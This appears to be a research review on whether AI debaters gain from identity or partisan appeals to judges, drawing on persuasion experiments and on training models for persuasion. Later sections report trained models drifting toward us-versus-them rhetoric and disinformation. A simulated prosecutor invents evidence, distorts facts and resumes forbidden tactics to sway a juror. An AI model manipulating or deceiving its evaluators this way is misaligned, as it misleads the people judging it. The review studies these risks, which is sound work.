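Using several judges may reduce the effect of party appeals. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of majority votes by groups of human judges rose from 43.1 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it, somewhat higher than individual judges reached. If a jury includes members of both parties and they hear the same speeches, "as a fellow Republican" may win some votes and lose others. It might even lose more than it wins, since the evidence that an out-party label reduces persuasion is stronger than the evidence that an in-party label increases it.

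Discussion among the judges could undo some of this protection. In panels of three copies of the same model, judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1 percent of the time during deliberation, compared with 8.2 percent for judges in the majority. The minority judges gave up correct answers more often than incorrect ones. Panels of seven judges, drawn from five models and given varied personas, did better, and deliberation raised their accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. No one has shown that human panels with members from different parties behave the same way.

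### Questions with no checkable answer

All of these experiments measure accuracy, so they can't show what happens on questions where nobody can say which verdict is correct. Suppose two debaters agree that a new immigration policy would slightly lower some residents' wages and greatly raise the newcomers' incomes, and one then calls the residents "the people who built this town." That debater has said nothing false, and if the judge sides with it, there is no correct answer to check the verdict against.

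The question matters because many of the tasks people want to use debate for are partly subjective, as *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* points out. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that making debaters tell the truth isn't enough, because a protocol can establish the right facts while a debater's framing still steers how the judge interprets them. An appeal to the judge's group could be one such framing, although sometimes it will just remind the judge of something they care about.

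Researchers can still measure whether the appeal changes verdicts. They could borrow the design of the detective debates, keep two opposing arguments about immigration fixed, and randomly choose which side speaks like a member of the judge's party. If judges tended to favor whichever side did so, they would be responding to something besides the merits, even though neither answer could be marked wrong. Letting the opponent reply to the appeal in half of the debates would show how much exposing it helps.

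Experiments on moral and political questions have so far mostly used models as listeners. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave pairs of models different personas and had them argue about 131 relationship dilemmas on which people disagreed. A persona's political ideology and personality affected the outcome most, and appeals to emotion and credibility declined as the debates went on. The debaters were trying to agree with each other, or at least were free to, and had no separate judge to persuade, so the decline might not show that longer debates leave less room for identity.

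*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) varied the speaker's politics more systematically. Simulated users with one of five political orientations argued with models about 62 political propositions. In one version, spanning 89,280 conversations, users of every orientation argued for both progressive and conservative positions. The models still adopted left-wing and right-wing users' positions at significantly different rates. The speaker's apparent politics seems to affect model listeners even when the positions argued are balanced, so replacing a partisan human judge with a model might not make the verdict neutral.

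## Will identity appeals gain force as models become more capable?

Language models will probably become somewhat more persuasive, but so far little evidence suggests that identity appeals will account for more of the effect. In the *Levers* experiments, the newest models gained the most from an instruction to use facts and lost the most from instructions to stress social norms or moral values. Training is a better reason to expect identity appeals to grow. A debater rewarded for winning verdicts will keep using whatever tactics win them, and in one experiment with simulated voters, models trained this way seemed to drift toward us-versus-them rhetoric.

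### Are larger models more persuasive?

In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 17 models that had no extra persuasion training. The largest took about 60,000 times as much compute (the total calculation used to train a model) as the smallest. On average, each tenfold increase in compute was associated with a 1.59-point larger persuasive effect (95 percent interval 1.07 to 2.13). In Study 1, a model with half a billion parameters moved opinions by 1.2 points, while one with 405 billion moved them by 8.7.

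The leading models of the time moved opinions by about 10.6 points, so a gain of 1.59 points from ten times the compute is modest. If this trend continued, doubling those models' effect would take more than four million times as much compute.

The trend was clearest among open models that the researchers trained for conversation in the same way, at 1.83 points per tenfold increase in compute (1.42 to 2.25). Commercial models showed no reliable trend (0.32 points, −1.18 to 1.85). Their developers use different and mostly secret post-training, which could hide an effect of compute. The compute figures are also outside estimates. GPT-4.5 probably took about five times as much compute as GPT-4o, and Grok-3 about twelve times as much. But the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3.

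Post-training seems to affect persuasiveness more than model size does. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and the two differed only in post-training. The fitted line predicts a slightly smaller gain, 3.19 points, from a hundredfold increase in compute. Whether identity appeals gain force may therefore depend more on what developers train models to do than on how large the models get.

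An earlier experiment found even less benefit from size when people read a single message. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models write 720 messages on ten US issues and tested the messages on 25,982 people. The leading models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Larger models seemed to do better mainly because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic, so further size adds little once a model can do both. Size may have mattered more in the *Levers* experiments because a capable model can also answer objections and find facts on demand in a conversation.

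Newer models are not obviously much more persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, between October 2025 and May 2026 in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a version of their comparison with debaters and canvassers. With the information prompt, these models moved opinions by 13 to 14 points. GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o had moved them by about 15 points with the same strategy in the *Levers* experiments. The policies were different, so the lower figures don't mean that models became less persuasive.

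### Which kind of appeal gained most?

Models could become more persuasive overall while identity appeals stay weak. *Levers* offers a rough test because it used the same eight prompts in each study while the models changed. The table shows how many points more or less persuasive three of the prompts were than the basic prompt.

| Part of the experiments | Models | Information | Social norms | Moral reframing |
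|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, first round | 13 models, from very small ones to GPT-4o | +1.41 | +0.54 | −0.53 |
| Study 1, second round | GPT-4o (August 2024) | +2.65 | +0.21 | −0.25 |
| Study 2 | Two sizes of Llama 3.1, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 | +2.05 | +0.32 | −0.77 |
| Study 3 | Two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Grok-3 | +2.81 | −0.91 | −1.82 |

From the first round to Study 3, the gap between information and social norms grew from 0.9 to 3.7 points, and the gap between information and moral reframing grew from 1.9 to 4.6 points. Both gaps narrowed slightly in Study 2, but they were widest with the newest set of models.

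The two identity prompts did worse in Study 3 than chance easily explains. The norms prompt did about 1.3 points worse than its average in the other three rows (95 percent interval 0.2 to 2.3), and moral reframing did about 1.4 points worse than its own average in those rows (0.3 to 2.4). These figures are calculated from the published estimates and probably exaggerate the contrast, because Study 3 was picked out after the fact as the most extreme row.

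Identity appeals may have lost force for reasons other than the models' growing ability. The set of policies changed after the first round and then stayed the same, and each study used a different mix of models. The basic prompt may also have become harder to beat. If a newer model already argues well with that prompt alone, any instruction that narrows its choices will look worse by comparison. Storytelling fell from +0.75 points in the second round to −0.80 in Study 3, and deep canvassing fell from −0.68 to −3.47, so the decline wasn't specific to identity appeals.

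Conversations about norms seem to have become more persuasive relative to the control group. By a rough calculation from the published averages, their effect rose from 8.6 points in the second round of Study 1 to 9.8 points in Study 3. The number of fact-checkable claims in these conversations also rose, from 3.3 to 12.0. At the usual 0.30 points per claim, the additional claims should have added about 2.6 points, more than twice the 1.2-point gain. The gain therefore gives no reason to think that the norm appeals themselves got stronger.

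Study 3 allows a cleaner comparison because participants talked with different models during the same weeks. For the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, the information prompt was 1.8 points more persuasive than the average of the other seven prompts. The advantage was 3.5 points for the March 2025 version, 2.8 for Grok-3 and 5.0 for GPT-4.5. Only GPT-4.5's advantage was clearly larger than the older GPT-4o's, but the estimates for all three newer models were higher. Newer models seem to be better at using facts when told to.

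Facts still had an advantage in 2026, at least in changing opinions. Across conditions in Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments, how much people felt they had learned correlated with how much their support for the petition rose, at 0.87 in the first study and 0.85 in the second, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The correlations between perceived learning and signing were −0.15 and −0.16, neither clearly different from zero. So even if facts keep gaining an advantage over identity appeals in changing opinions, they might not do so in getting people to act.

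Neither the *Levers* ranking nor these comparisons measure *c* + *d*, what an identity appeal adds to a full set of facts. That gain could grow even while prompts built around identity keep becoming less persuasive relative to other prompts.

### What does training for persuasion reward?

The prompts specified which strategy models should use. During training, a model can find its own strategy, so it matters whether training rewards identity appeals.

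The reward model in the *Levers* experiments had some of this freedom. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 conversations from Study 1, then used it to choose among 12 or 20 drafts of each reply. They did not instruct it to favor facts or any other strategy.

The reward model's choices raised the persuasive effect of open models by 2.32 points, from a baseline of 7.3, and shifted conversations toward facts, adding 1.15 claims per conversation. According to the preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, the reward model also raised the effect of the smaller version of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to about 9, level with or ahead of the much larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

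However, the additional claims explain only a small part of the gain, about 0.35 points (1.15 claims at 0.30 points each). People also said they had learned more, by 3.3 points on a 100-point scale. The link between learning and opinion across the prompts suggests that this would be worth about 1.3 points, so the replies may have contained better facts as well as more of them. That still leaves about 1 point, which could come from clearer writing, better answers to objections, or a sense that the model was on the listener's side. The published results don't break down the chosen replies by strategy, so they don't show whether identity appeals became more common.

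The test was also a limited one. All the drafts for a given reply came from the same prompt, so the reward model could pick the best way of stressing norms but couldn't drop norms for facts, or the reverse. It raised the effect of commercial models by only 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter. (Giving it data about the listener made no clear difference.)

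The researchers also searched the dataset for the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt, training and personal data. The 500 conversations that their statistical model rated highest moved opinions by 15.9 points and contained 22.5 factual claims on average, compared with 9.4 points and 5.6 claims for the average conversation.

Choosing among drafts is weaker than reinforcement learning, which changes the model so that it writes more of whatever earned a reward. Over many rounds, the model can learn tactics it would rarely have used at the start.

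El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used a simpler method that also trains a model on its own winning messages. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote campaign statements based on the biographies of congressional candidates. For each candidate, GPT-4o mini simulated 20 voters with different personas, and each voter chose between two statements. El and Zou then trained each model on the statement that most voters chose. In a second version, each model also learned to predict the voters' comments.

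After training, the models won 52 to 55 percent of contests against their untrained versions. The share of statements with populist rhetoric rose from 26.7 to about 30 percent for Qwen and from 23.0 to between 24.5 and 25.0 percent for Llama, and disinformation also increased. In one example, the untrained model's statement called a candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution", while the trained models' statements attacked "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". The models had been instructed to stay truthful and had not been asked to name an enemy.

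As in debate, two speakers here compete for one audience's choice, and casting opponents as outsiders is a kind of identity appeal. But the increase in populism is small. The test covered 1,024 candidates, and a rough interval for Qwen's rise of 3.3 percentage points runs from about −0.6 to 7.2, so the rise could be due to chance, although the share went up in all four comparisons. Llama also gained more votes than Qwen while its populism increased less, so something other than populism may explain the added votes. A model playing a voter from a short persona may also respond to partisan language more predictably than a real person would. El and Zou checked their results with human participants only for sales pitches, where people preferred the trained model's version 56 percent of the time.

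Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) came closer to training on a judge's verdict in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They used 1,221 criminal trials held at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. A small Qwen model argued for the prosecution over three turns, a larger one played the juror, and the prosecutor's reward was mainly the rise in the juror's belief that the defendant was guilty. When that belief started at 10 percent, 100 steps of training increased the average rise from 49 to 86 percentage points for one prosecutor and from 37 to 86 for another.

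The prosecutors achieved this partly by making things up. With the stubborn juror, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also distorted real evidence more often and simply told the juror what to believe. Optimization again pushed them toward using information, but much of it was false, and the trials had no opponent who might have exposed the inventions.

The experiment is a weak test of identity appeals because a simulated juror in a murder trial from 1804 has no political party for the prosecutor to appeal to. Wei and colleagues list 42 strategies, including social proof, loyalty and shared values, but concentrate on the 11 they class as misaligned, such as threats and false information.

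Training of this kind is also becoming more precise. A single verdict at the end of a debate doesn't show which of the speaker's moves earned it. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead measures a simulated listener's internal state after every turn and rewards each turn separately. If the same method worked for debate, a phrase like "people like us" would be rewarded separately for swaying the judge, and the model would learn sooner to use it throughout its speeches.

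### How identity appeals could still get stronger

Training can exploit effects too small for most experiments to detect. If an appeal raised a model's win rate from 50 to 53 percent, an experiment would need about 2,200 debates to detect the difference reliably, but a training run can include many more.

This argument assumes that the judges used in training respond to identity appeals. Human verdicts are expensive, so developers would probably rely mostly on model judges, and a debater would then learn what persuades models. That might include identity appeals, since DeepSeek V3.1 responded more to elite cues than to information in Geng and colleagues' experiments. But tactics learned from model judges might not persuade people. If human judges came from both parties, an appeal that won over Republicans would often lose Democrats, so training would reward it only if the debater could tell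 which party a judge belonged to.

Developers could also penalize identity appeals. Wei and colleagues first told the prosecutor which tactics were forbidden, but it soon returned to them during training. Subtracting points for each forbidden tactic worked better. After 200 steps, the average number of forbidden tactics per trial fell by more than half, though the prosecutor also improved less at persuading. But a penalty covers only the tactics listed. Wei and colleagues list loyalty appeals and shared values as acceptable strategies, so their penalty could push a debater away from false evidence and toward appeals to the judge's group.

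More capable models may also be better at working out who the judge is. A judge who writes "government overreach" in a question has given the debater a hint, and some chatbots already keep notes about their users between conversations. Suppose that an appeal to the right party gains *g* points, an appeal to the wrong one loses *l* points, and the debater guesses correctly with probability *p*. Then:

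expected gain = *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*

If, for example, a wrong guess loses 2 points and a right one gains 1, the appeal helps on average only when the debater guesses right more than two-thirds of the time. The average gain is 0.4 points at 80 percent accuracy and 0.85 at 95 percent, so better guessing would more than double the benefit without making the appeal itself more persuasive. The debater could gain more by using the appeal only when its guess was fairly likely to be right.

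But even perfect guessing cannot raise the expected gain above *g*, which is small. In the role-play experiment with GPT-4, messages in the voice of the reader's own party were no more persuasive on average than messages with no role, so *g* may be zero. It may be larger for an open party cue. Debate organizers can also keep *p* low by hiding the judge's past writing from the debaters and giving them no memory of earlier debates.

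Identity appeals may also become more worthwhile because each additional fact adds less. In Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI with human experts, each doubling of the number of claims was associated with about the same gain in persuasion. If the number of claims explains all of the 4.2 points that the AI lost when it made about 12 claims instead of 37, a thirteenth claim adds about 0.3 points and a thirty-eighth adds about 0.1. An identity appeal worth 0.2 points that takes up as much space as one claim would then add less than the thirteenth claim but more than the thirty-eighth.

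Word limits in debates can delay that point. The AI that made 37 claims wrote nearly 300 words per message, while Carro and colleagues allowed their debaters 100. A debater that can make only a few claims has more to gain from another good one. It can also look for better facts instead of more facts, or use its words to refute its opponent. Party cues seemed to lose value when Tappin and McKay gave people information about a policy, so identity appeals may also lose value as the judge learns more.

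The last argument that identity appeals will gain force is that early models imitated partisans poorly. In 2023, readers recognized the party GPT-4 was imitating only 46 percent of the time, and a newer model could probably write a more convincing imitation. For example, it might address the different worries of Republican farmers and Republican bankers instead of using the same patriotic phrases for both.

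Style may not have been the main problem, though. Kim and colleagues' chatbots announced their party, and the estimated advantage of the in-group chatbot was still only 0.7 points. It would also still be odd for a party's supporter to argue against the party's position, even with more natural wording.

The experiments also lag behind current models. The petition study included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the comparison with experts included GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, but the expert comparison used only the information prompt in its tests of political opinion. The *Levers* experiments tested the norms and moral reframing prompts only on models from spring 2025 or earlier. The prompts' decline between January and May 2025 is too short a trend to project onto the stronger models now in use. Giving the same eight prompts to current models would show whether the decline has continued.
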